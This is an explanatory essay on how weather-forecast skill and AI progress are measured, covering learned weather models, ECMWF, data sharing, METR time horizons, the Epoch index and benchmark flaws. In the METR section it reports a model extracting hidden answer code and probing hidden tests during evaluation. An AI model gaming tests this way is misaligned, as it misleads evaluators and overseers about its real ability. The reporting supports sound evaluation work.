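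Pangu-Weather and GraphCast both make longer forecasts by using their own predictions as the next input, so errors can build up at every step. Pangu-Weather consists of four models with different step lengths and uses as few steps as possible. For a 31-hour forecast, it takes steps of 24, six and one hours. GraphCast always takes six-hour steps, but its developers trained it on chains of up to 12 steps, so its training included forecasting from its own imperfect predictions.

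WeatherBench 2 tested the models on 2020, a year outside their training data, and largely followed WMO's scoring rules, including the 1.5-degree grid. Both models had smaller errors than ECMWF's main single forecast on many measures. They also had smaller errors than ECMWF's ensemble average for the first three to six days, but after that the ensemble average did better.

The models were not compared under quite the same conditions. The learned models started from ERA5, which includes observations from up to nine hours after the start time, while ECMWF's forecast started from an analysis available at the time. GraphCast's errors differed by up to 5 per cent depending on whether ERA5 included observations from the next nine hours or only the next three. The learned models were also scored against ERA5, and the physics-based model against ECMWF's operational analysis. Scoring both against ERA5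 would have given the physics-based forecast an error at its start time, because it started from a different analysis.

WeatherBench 2 reduces the unfairness in two ways. It includes versions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast that start from ECMWF's operational analysis, and physics-based forecasts that start from ERA5. The second comparison is still flawed because the physics-based forecasts use an older model, from 2016, at a lower resolution.

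The way the archive was made also affects the learned models' errors, which zigzag every six hours when measured against ECMWF's forecast. ERA5 processes observations in 12-hour batches. Within a batch, a model only has to imitate the physics-based model behind ERA5. When the next batch begins, it also has to predict how new observations will change the analysis, which is harder. Such a model therefore learns partly how ECMWF makes its analyses, as well as how the weather behaves.

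### AIFS at ECMWF

ECMWF has run its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), operationally since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the version released that August. ECMWF trained this version first on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022 and then on its own operational analyses for 2016 to 2022. Training took about three days, and a ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

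For 2023, which was not in the training data, AIFS forecasts for the northern hemisphere were as good as forecasts the physics-based model made 12 to 24 hours less far ahead. Its rainfall forecasts gained about a day of lead time when checked against weather-station measurements. An earlier version had sometimes predicted negative rain and too much drizzle, so the developers added a final step that sets negative values to zero. A separate experiment without this step showed that it accounted for most of the improvement in rainfall forecasts.

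AIFS still has the weakness illustrated by the two-town example, because its training minimises squared errors. It too rarely predicts days with more than 10 millimetres of precipitation, and the physics-based model was better at telling such days from others. AIFS also predicts too many partly cloudy skies, when the sky over a weather station is most often either clear or overcast. But it can predict extremes. It forecast the record snowfall on the American Gulf coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based model did. The developers selected this case, though, and one success doesn't show how often AIFS raises false alarms.

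An ensemble can represent uncertainty without blurring every forecast. ECMWF's 51-member version of AIFS became operational in July 2025, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a study of weather data for renewable energy in the Alps. Researchers have also extended AIFS to the sea. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that, when checked against buoys and satellites, AIFS's medium-range errors for wave height were about 10 per cent smaller than those of ECMWF's operational wave model, equivalent to about one extra day of lead time.

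ECMWF still runs its physics-based model, which supplies the starting analysis for AIFS. Moldovan and colleagues recommend retraining AIFS regularly on recent analyses, because each upgrade of the physics-based model changes the analyses slightly. They also attribute most of the gains in variables other than rainfall to more training data and more recent analyses. AIFS can produce a forecast on one processor, but it depends on the satellites, the balloons and the supercomputer that prepares the analysis.

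### Forecasting directly from observations

Most learned weather models still started from such an analysis in October 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). *FuXiWeather2* (2026) calls them "reanalysis emulators rather than standalone forecasting systems". *DAWP* (2025) lists the drawbacks of this dependence as delays, limited use of the available observations and continued reliance on physics-based systems. Several groups are therefore trying to forecast directly from instrument readings.

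*HealDA* (2026) describes a system that replaces only the analysis. It estimates the state of the atmosphere from a few hours of satellite, balloon, aircraft and buoy readings, and a separate learned model uses that estimate to make a forecast. It works without a first guess, which normally supplies most of an analysis's value. Once trained, it needs no physics-based analysis, but it was trained to reproduce ERA5, so its training still depended on a physics-based system. FuXiWeather2 trains on both ERA5 and raw observations, so the observations can correct some of ERA5's errors.

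Huracan, a model from researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University, also takes only observations as inputs. *Huracan* (2025) claims accuracy comparable to that of ECMWF's ensemble, using fewer observations. If other groups confirm this, a forecasting centre could do without the costly daily analysis. ECMWF's GraphDOP avoids gridded analyses even in training, learning instead to predict future observations, such as what a satellite will measure tomorrow.

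A model trained on ERA5 may repeat its errors, and a test against ERA5 will not reveal them. *WeatherReal* (2024) therefore provides a benchmark of weather station readings. These are closer to what people experience, but stations are unevenly distributed, so a model could score well because it does well in the regions with the most stations.

*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) presents ObsCast, a regional system that makes the most complete break so far from physics-based models, using none in either training or forecasting. Its developers suggest that organisations with enough local observations could improve forecasts for their own area without building a conventional forecasting system. They would avoid much of the cost of the computer and the modelling staff, but would still need weather stations. Countries with few working stations,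 where the exchange of observations is weakest, would have little data to train such a model on.

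## How much shared data and pooled institutions improved the forecasts

Forecasts gained about a day of useful range per decade while countries were exchanging more observations and ECMWF was growing. Over the same period, computers became much faster and scientists wrote better models, so the gain alone doesn't show how much sharing contributed. ECMWF attributes the rise in its scores since 1980 to better input data, better analysis techniques and a better model.

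### The record since 1980

In *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, Simmons and Hollingsworth reviewed forecasts from three global systems around 2001. Over the previous decade, northern hemisphere forecasts of sea-level pressure and 500-hectopascal height had gained about a day of range at the same accuracy. Southern hemisphere forecasts had gained as much in only three years.

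Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere were much worse than those for the Northern Hemisphere until the early 1980s, according to Riishojgaard and colleagues. Southern forecasts then improved faster than northern ones for about 20 years, and since the 2000s the two have improved together.

*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that large errors in the ECMWF ensemble's forecasts of temperature near the ground, defined as a continuous ranked probability score above 5 °C, have fallen from about 7 per cent of cases 20 years ago to about 3 per cent now. Three days ahead, the centre's main single forecast misplaces tropical cyclones by slightly less than 150 kilometres on average, its smallest error so far.

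The scores do not rise every year. ECMWF once investigated a period in which its main forecast seemed to stop improving, although each upgrade had done well in tests. The atmosphere is easier to predict in some years than in others, which can hide an improvement. Rainfall scores, for example, began to fall in 2022. Forecasts made from the ERA5 reanalysis got worse at the same time, though the system that produced them had not changed, so Haiden and colleagues suspected the weather rather than the model. The scores have since recovered.

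### Old observations in a modern system

Researchers can make the same comparison over much longer periods by using the same model to run forecasts from ERA5, which can start on any date since 1950. If these forecasts improve over the years, the cause must be more or better observations, or weather that was easier to predict. Riishojgaard and colleagues averaged the scores over two years at a time, which removes much of the effect of the weather.

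For Australia and New Zealand, the forecasts from ERA5 improved very sharply around 1979, the year of the Global Weather Experiment. Countries began deploying large numbers of drifting buoys that year. Polar-orbiting satellites were providing better temperature soundings, and analysts were estimating winds by tracking clouds in satellite images. Much of Australia's weather comes from oceans where there had been few atmospheric measurements. Countries kept up the improved observations after the experiment ended, and the forecasts stayed better.

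Europe gained less in 1979 because it already had more observations. ERA5 forecasts for Europe had already improved in the 1950s, when countries added balloon stations and completed a network of weather ships, and again in the 1970s, with the first operational soundings from space. From 1979, forecasts for the two regions were largely similar in quality, and both improved fairly steadily as observations became better and more plentiful.

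The 1979 jump in forecast quality is probably the best evidence that a joint observing effort improved forecasts, since the model was the same before and after. But Riishojgaard and colleagues conclude that ECMWF's operational forecasts improved in the 1980s and 1990s mainly because of better models and better use of the data.

It is impossible to divide the credit exactly, because a better model gets more out of the same observations. In this invented example, the figures are days of useful forecast range:

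| | Old model | New model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old observations | 4 | 5.5 |
| New observations | 5 | 7.5 |

The total gain is 3.5 days. The new observations add one day to the old model's range but two days to the new model's. In a comparison based on ERA5, which uses a modern model, the observations would therefore account for two days of the gain and the model for 1.5. If the old model were used throughout, the observations would account for one day and the model for 2.5. Both calculations are correct. The southern hemisphere before satellites was probably an extreme case, in which even a much better model could have done little with so few readings.

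Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, tried to divide up 30 years of gains. They used forecasts from ERA-Interim, ERA5's predecessor, to estimate the effect of additional observations. They also used a simple model of how forecast errors grow. Leaving out the limit that errors reach in very long forecasts, its basic form is

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=\alpha E+\beta$$

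Here $E$ is the error, $\alpha$ is the rate at which existing errors grow, and $\beta$ is the new error that the weather model adds each day. If existing errors double every two days and the analysis starts with an error of $E_0$, the error after six days is $8E_0+7\beta/\alpha$. If $E_0$ and $\beta/\alpha$ are both 5 metres, the six-day error is 75 metres. Halving $E_0$ reduces it to 55 metres, and halving $\beta$ reduces it to 57.5 metres. By fitting this equation to a centre's errors at different ranges, researchers can estimate whether the analysis error or the model error has fallen.

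Källén and Magnusson attributed most of the gain to model improvements, with a large contribution from better starting conditions around 2000 and a smaller one from additional observations. But Magnusson, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations* that work by the same two researchers found similar contributions from the model and the starting conditions, so it is uncertain which of the two contributed more.

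The ERA-Interim forecasts all date from the satellite era, so the small estimated contribution from additional observations leaves out the benefit of having satellites at all. The estimate also covers only the middle of the weather-bearing atmosphere, and only outside the tropics.

Forecasts improved fastest between 1995 and 2005, according to Magnusson and colleagues. In 1997 ECMWF began fitting a model run to readings spread over several hours, comparing each reading with the model's state at the time the instrument took it. The centre also learned to use satellite data better. These were scientific advances, but they would have improved forecasts much less without observations from the whole globe.

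### Forecasts with observations removed

Withholding observations from a modern forecasting system measures their current value more directly. In *The impact of satellite data on NWP*, McNally (2014) reran ECMWF's forecasts for March to June 2014 without satellite data, which made up about 90 per cent of all observations. Southern hemisphere forecasts lost about two days of skill, so a five-day forecast was about as good as a seven-day forecast normally is. When he removed all the non-satellite data instead, southern forecasts lost almost no skill. In the northern hemisphere the non-satellite data mattered more, but removing the satellite data still did more harm overall.

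The estimate of two days depends on how the experimenter weights the readings against the first guess. If a reading and the first guess have equal typical errors, each gets half the weight. Without satellites the first guess is less accurate, so the remaining readings should count for more. McNally therefore doubled the assumed error of the first guess, which would raise a reading's weight from one-half to four-fifths if the two errors had started out equal. When he kept the old weights, the loss at day five was more than three days.

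In *Global observing system experiments in the ECMWF assimilation system* (2019), Bormann, Lawrence and Farnan withheld smaller groups of observations over eight months. ECMWF has also tested the loss of European and American polar-orbiting satellites.

| Observations removed | Area | Increase in error | Skill lost | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| All satellite data | Southern hemisphere | not stated | 2 days at day 5 | McNally |
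| European and American polar satellites | Southern hemisphere | about 30% | about 24 hours | ECMWF |
| European and American polar satellites | Europe and North America | 10% | about 12 hours | ECMWF |
| Microwave satellite readings | Southern hemisphere | 11% at day 3 | 6–7 hours at day 3 | Bormann and colleagues |
| All non-satellite observations | Northern hemisphere | 10% at day 3 | 6–7 hours at day 3 | Bormann and colleagues |

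When the researchers removed microwave and infrared satellite readings together, forecasts lost more than the sum of the two separate losses, because each type of reading could partly make up for the absence of the other. Tests that remove one system at a time therefore understate the systems' combined value. This overlap has probably grown. Kelly and Thépaut, in *Evaluation of the impact of the space component*, counted more than 40 satellite sensors in use, four times as many as in 2001, and by 2021 ECMWF was processing data from about 90 satellite instruments.

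The polar satellites provide the closest thing to a test of sharing between owners. Losing both the European and the American satellites would reduce the skill of Europe's forecasts by about 12 hours, or roughly five years of average progress. Losing only one of the two sets makes forecasts only slightly worse. American satellites therefore add rather little to European forecasts in an ordinary year, but much more in a year when a European satellite fails.

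Average scores can also hide large errors in single storms. ECMWF reran its forecasts of Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey in October 2012, without data from polar-orbiting satellites. Four to five days ahead, these forecasts gave no useful warning of the New Jersey landfall. They kept the storm well out in the Atlantic and brought it ashore a day late, in Maine. Letting the system adapt its weights to the missing data recovered part of the lost accuracy. The same satellites may have made little difference to forecasts of many other storms.

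Whether removing data appears to improve or worsen a forecast can depend on what researchers check the forecast against. Bormann and colleagues removed all non-satellite observations and looked at 12-hour forecasts of high-altitude wind over the northern hemisphere. Errors grew by 8 per cent when measured against balloon readings and by more than 40 per cent against ECMWF's operational analysis, but shrank by 12 per cent against each experiment's own analysis. An analysis made with few readings stays close to the first guess, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. The results agree better from about day three or four, so the medium-range losses in the table are more reliable.

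In spring 2020 the pandemic grounded much of the world's airline fleet, so forecasting centres lost many of their aircraft reports. This was like an experiment in withholding data, but nobody could run the same forecasts with the missing reports included. ECMWF's *Forecast performance in 2020* reports that skill kept rising that year and attributes the rise to upgrades in June 2019 and June 2020. Its headline scores are 12-month averages, so they would smooth out a drop in skill that lasted a few months, and the upgrades would have offset it.

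The 2019 experiments suggest a rough upper limit on how much skill was lost with some of the aircraft reports. Removing all non-satellite observations reduced skill at day three in the northern hemisphere by six to seven hours. Aircraft reports are only one kind of non-satellite observation, so losing some of them should have had a smaller effect. Forecasts gain about a day of skill per decade, or 2.4 hours a year, so a two-hour loss would have cancelled ten months of progress and still been hard to see in the annual scores.

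### ECMWF and the national centres

The large national centres receive much the same observations as ECMWF through the exchange, so differences in data can explain only a small part of the gap in forecast skill. Haiden and colleagues put ECMWF's lead over the other centres at about a third of a day in forecasting the large-scale flow in the northern hemisphere. At the usual rate of progress, the others are a little over three years behind.

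ECMWF's lead is smaller for some forecasts and absent for others. When forecasts were checked against balloon readings, the German weather service's had slightly smaller errors than ECMWF's at day one for some variables. The German service also led at short range for temperature near the ground, but ECMWF led in the medium range. For ensemble forecasts of rainfall, ECMWF led only from day five, although the other centres' forecasts came from an archive with coarser grids, which may have affected the short-range result. National services on ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee noted that the centre does not generally lead on surface weather, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*.

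To find out why ECMWF's forecasts were better than the American centre's, Magnusson and colleagues ran a new American model from ECMWF's analyses and again from American ones. They compared the results with both centres' operational forecasts, using one forecast every five days for a year from August 2015. They checked all the forecasts against British analyses to avoid favouring either centre.

When the American model started from ECMWF's analyses (estimates of the atmosphere's initial state), its five-to-seven-day forecasts were about as good as ECMWF's own. Both were significantly better than forecasts that started from American analyses. Most of ECMWF's lead at that range therefore came from its better analyses.

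The choice of model still mattered. In the northern hemisphere, the new American model beat the older one when both started from American analyses. When forecasts were consistently too high or too low, the model was usually the cause. Over the United States, forecasts that shared a model had the most similar errors on a given day, even when they started from different analyses. The researchers suspect that the models differed in how they slowed the air over the Rocky Mountains.

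ECMWF's analyses could be better even without better observations, because the forecast model supplies the first guess and a better model therefore produces a better analysis. ECMWF's model had a grid spacing of about nine kilometres and 137 levels, compared with 13 kilometres and 64 levels in the American operational model. ECMWF also ran 25 parallel analyses to estimate the uncertainty in its first guess. All this takes computing power as well as scientific work. Magnusson and colleagues measured the combined effect and could not say how much each factor contributed.

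A better model can improve forecasts further without new observations. In 2026 ECMWF started its machine-learned and physics-based models from identical analyses. By day five the learned model was ahead by about half a day in the northern hemisphere, a day in the southern hemisphere and a day and a half in the tropics. The physics-based model ran on a coarser grid than in daily use, which probably widened the gap. In routine scoring, Haiden and colleagues found that the learned models led by about a third of a day in the northern hemisphere, as large a lead as ECMWF's physics-based model had over the national centres.

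### Whether pooling produced the lead

ECMWF credits its partnerships with strengthening "Europe's collective capability". It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is hard to dispute for most of its members, which could never have paid for a comparable centre alone. This does not show that pooling is also why ECMWF does better than the national centres.

Money could also explain ECMWF's lead. A centre with more to spend can buy a larger computer and hire more scientists, whether its funds come from 23 states or one. The United States has a larger economy than all of ECMWF's members combined, so it could have paid for an equally good centre by itself. Because it was still behind, ECMWF's advantage seems to depend on how much governments choose to spend on global forecasting, or on how well they spend it. A proper test would compare what each centre spends on global forecasting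 alone, since a national service's total budget also covers stations, warnings and local forecasts.

ECMWF also has a narrower mission than any national service. It leads most clearly in medium-range forecasts of the large-scale flow, which it was founded to produce, and less clearly in forecasts of next-day temperature and rain, which are central to national services' work. This difference suggests that its lead comes at least partly from specialisation rather than pooling. One rich country could presumably get a similar result by setting up an equally specialised centre.

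In Europe, though, the effects of pooling are hard to separate from those of specialisation. ECMWF could concentrate on the medium range because its members kept their national services, which issue warnings and answer to the public. A government that set up its own specialised centre would have to protect it from urgent requests for other work. ECMWF has many member states, so no single government can easily redirect it. Pooling may therefore have helped partly by keeping ECMWF's mission narrow.

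Most of the improvement must have another explanation, because the national centres improved too. All three systems that Simmons and Hollingsworth studied improved considerably, and the differences between their analyses shrank. The centres all had a growing supply of observations, published research and faster computers. At a day per decade, forecasts have gained about four and a half days since ECMWF began operations in 1979. ECMWF's lead of a third of a day is about 7 per cent of that gain.

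This percentage could be too low as a measure of what pooling achieved, because when national centres adopt methods that ECMWF publishes, their forecasts improve and ECMWF's lead shrinks. It could also be too high, since some of the scientists who moved to Reading would otherwise have improved the British, French or German model.

The success of learned models is also evidence both for and against the need for pooled institutions. Google DeepMind's GraphCast scores about as well as ECMWF's own learned model, so a company outside the pooled institution has matched it in one part of forecasting. But GraphCast was trained on ECMWF's archive and starts its forecasts from ECMWF's analyses, and Haiden and colleagues found that such models tend to lose some of their lead over time without retraining.

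Even a country with its own global centre benefits from other countries' forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center routinely consults five global forecasting centres, three of them foreign, as well as three regional systems. Its errors in forecasting the paths of Atlantic storms have fallen considerably since 1990. Ranking the centres doesn't measure this benefit, because it leaves out how a second good forecast helps a forecaster judge the first.

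### Forecasting without an exchange

Removing a satellite's data from a computer run shows how much the data improve the forecast, but not what would have happened if countries had refused to share them. The United States would probably have launched most of its weather satellites even without international sharing. To measure the value of sharing to one country, a centre would have to withhold all observations from other countries, including those that went into the first guess.

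The result would vary greatly between countries. Ireland would have only a few stations and could forecast perhaps a day ahead, while the United States would still have satellites that observe the whole globe. But the experiment would assume that countries keep measuring the same things after they stop sharing data. Some might build more stations to replace the missing data, and others might close stations that were easier to justify as part of a worldwide system.

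The effect of the rules of exchange is even harder to assess. Resolution 40 may have prevented the exchange from collapsing in 1995, but there are no scores showing how forecasts would have done after a collapse. Comparing forecasts from before and after 1995 is little help, because ECMWF introduced its new method of analysis two years later, just as satellite data were improving. Comparing countries that share more data with those that share less doesn't work either, because both use forecasts based on the common pool.

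Common scores may have sped up progress by showing each centre where it was behind. A director who can show that a neighbour's five-day forecast is better has a strong argument for a new computer. But the main global centres all exchange scores, so there is no similar group without common scores to compare them with. The centres might have improved almost as quickly by reading each other's research and checking their own forecasts every morning.

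## What is measured about AI progress, and what goes unmeasured

A weather centre that runs a ten-day forecast twice a day can check about 730 forecasts a year against the weather that followed. Someone who predicts in January what AI systems will be able to do in December gets one result, and only if those abilities are measured. Trend trackers publish regular figures on AI progress, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish some about themselves. In November 2026 these figures pointed to different conclusions about whether progress had sped up over the previous year.

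### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR is funded mainly by philanthropies and that the large AI companies give it free computing credits for helping to test their models. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours.

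METR first times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, it records four hours. Where it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

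An AI system then attempts every task about six to eight times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure, and staff look for cheating. Finally METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. The formula in METR (2026) can be written as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the chance is one-half, so $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other.

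Suppose a system has an $h$ of four hours and a $\beta$ of 1. It should complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is one hour. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the 50 per cent horizon would still be four hours, but the 80 per cent horizon would be only 15 minutes. A task's length is only part of what makes it hard for an AI system. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but it completed a third of the tasks of about that length every time and failed another third every time.

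METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. For that update, METR moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source testing framework from Britain's AI Security Institute.

METR recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier, partly because some were no longer publicly available. METR cannot test a model on new tasks once the developer has withdrawn it, whereas ECMWF can rerun old forecasts from its archive.

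A steady doubling time also need not mean steady improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

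### Where the tasks run out

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its estimates were already imprecise in February, when it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about five hours to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as telling readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

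With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the change should only have helped it. This happened because occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed its midpoint further out. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which reduced recent 50 per cent horizons by up to a fifth.

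The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks recorded as longest are probably more often overestimated than underestimated, which would make the best models look better than they are. One attempted correction suggested a reduction of about 30 per cent, but METR could not rule out any figure from zero to 60 per cent.

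Cheating caused a larger problem when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its trial submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the horizon with three different treatments of such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
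|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR's standard method gives the lowest figure, but METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Because that judgement partly depends on the trend, forecasters can't use it as an independent test of whether the trend has continued.

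METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. New tasks extend the range of measurement but make it harder to tell a change in the models from a change in the test.

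### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles public data on AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored. Any single benchmark is useful for only a short time, since early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks of different difficulty into one long scale, using a statistical model from educational testing. A model with capability $C$ should score

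$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

on a benchmark with difficulty $D$, where $\alpha$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch fits all the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ together, from every available score.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 for two benchmarks, and one model scores 88 per cent on the easier benchmark and 50 per cent on the harder one. The harder benchmark is then two units more difficult. An old model that was tested only on the easier benchmark and scored 50 per cent is two units below the first model. A new model that was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 73 per cent is one unit above the first model. The old and new models are therefore three units apart, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

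Points on this scale have no natural size, so Epoch defines them by assigning fixed scores to two well-known models. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167, according to Epoch's page on that model. The 17-point difference has no everyday meaning, unlike a difference in time horizon.

The index can also be no better than the benchmarks in it. Its formula makes the gap between scores of 98 and 99 per cent as large as the gap between 50 and 67 per cent, so a few faulty questions can have a large effect. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a series on Epoch's website, takes its figures directly from METR, so finding the same trend in both places does not independently confirm it.

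### Training compute estimated from outside

Epoch also estimates training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer used to train a model. More compute has usually produced more capable models, so forecasters use it to project progress. Developers often keep the figure secret. If a developer has published the number $N$ of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number $D$ of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, a rule of thumb gives the compute:

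$$C\approx 6ND$$

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about $3.6\times10^{25}$ operations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation includes only those parameters.

When the developer publishes neither number, Epoch can instead multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run, and the fraction of the top speed that the chips reach in practice. For example, 16,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, would also perform about $3.6\times10^{25}$ operations if they ran for 75 days at 35 per cent of their top speed.

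But an outsider may know only that the run lasted between 50 and 100 days and that the chips reached between 25 and 50 per cent of their top speed. The answer could then be anywhere from $1.7\times10^{25}$ to $6.9\times10^{25}$. Epoch has sometimes inferred compute from a model's benchmark scores instead, and such an estimate cannot be used to show that compute explains the scores.

Even an exact figure for a training run leaves out the experiments that led to it, which matters for explaining progress. After seeing private data, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused a recent acceleration at Anthropic. Outside estimates could hardly have established that.

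### Full marks, wrong answers and leaked questions

FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, shows how quickly a hard test can become useless for comparing the best models. When Epoch launched the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

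The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors that affected 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Models improved enormously even allowing for the errors, but the errors could easily change the ranking of two models whose scores are a few points apart.

OpenAI had found similar problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. In February 2026 it released an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent), or about 16 per cent of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every task correctly might therefore have scored only 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training. This would have helped them most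 on the faulty tasks, where a solution has to match details missing from the task description. In September Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed".

Leaked answers are hard to tell from real ability, even with a careful comparison. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public. Removing them lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40 per cent, to a little over seven hours, but changed those of most other models by only 5 to 10 per cent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the model's high scores on these tasks were probably legitimate, because they came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks of a kind the model was generally good at.

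Nobody can train a model on tomorrow's weather, so new forecasts can be scored against data the model has never seen. Each day's weather also provides a new test, whereas someone has to write and check every AI benchmark. A good benchmark may become too easy before its makers have found all the mistakes in it.

### Figures that developers publish about themselves

Outside testers mostly measure models after release, but developers track models during training and measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

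OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents completed 23 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46 per cent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Rates differed greatly by type of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

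These two series cannot be combined, because Anthropic's index is a share of work that includes tasks done with people, while OpenAI's figures are success rates on tasks of a given length. Either series could also drift. A success rate will understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks the agents can do and hand over only those.

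Public and private figures differ most on the speed of progress. Epoch's public index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no obvious recent change of pace. Anthropic's own version of the index includes unreleased models. On that version, its models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders cannot collect the newest and most informative data points, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the rate had not changed.

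METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the company's use of AI. Staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both figures could be roughly right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. But informal polls are weak evidence, and METR called the self-reports challenging to interpret.

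Other researchers can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of what made training faster might well help a rival. Weather data doesn't carry the same risk, since a temperature reading from Iceland doesn't show anyone how to build a better thermometer.

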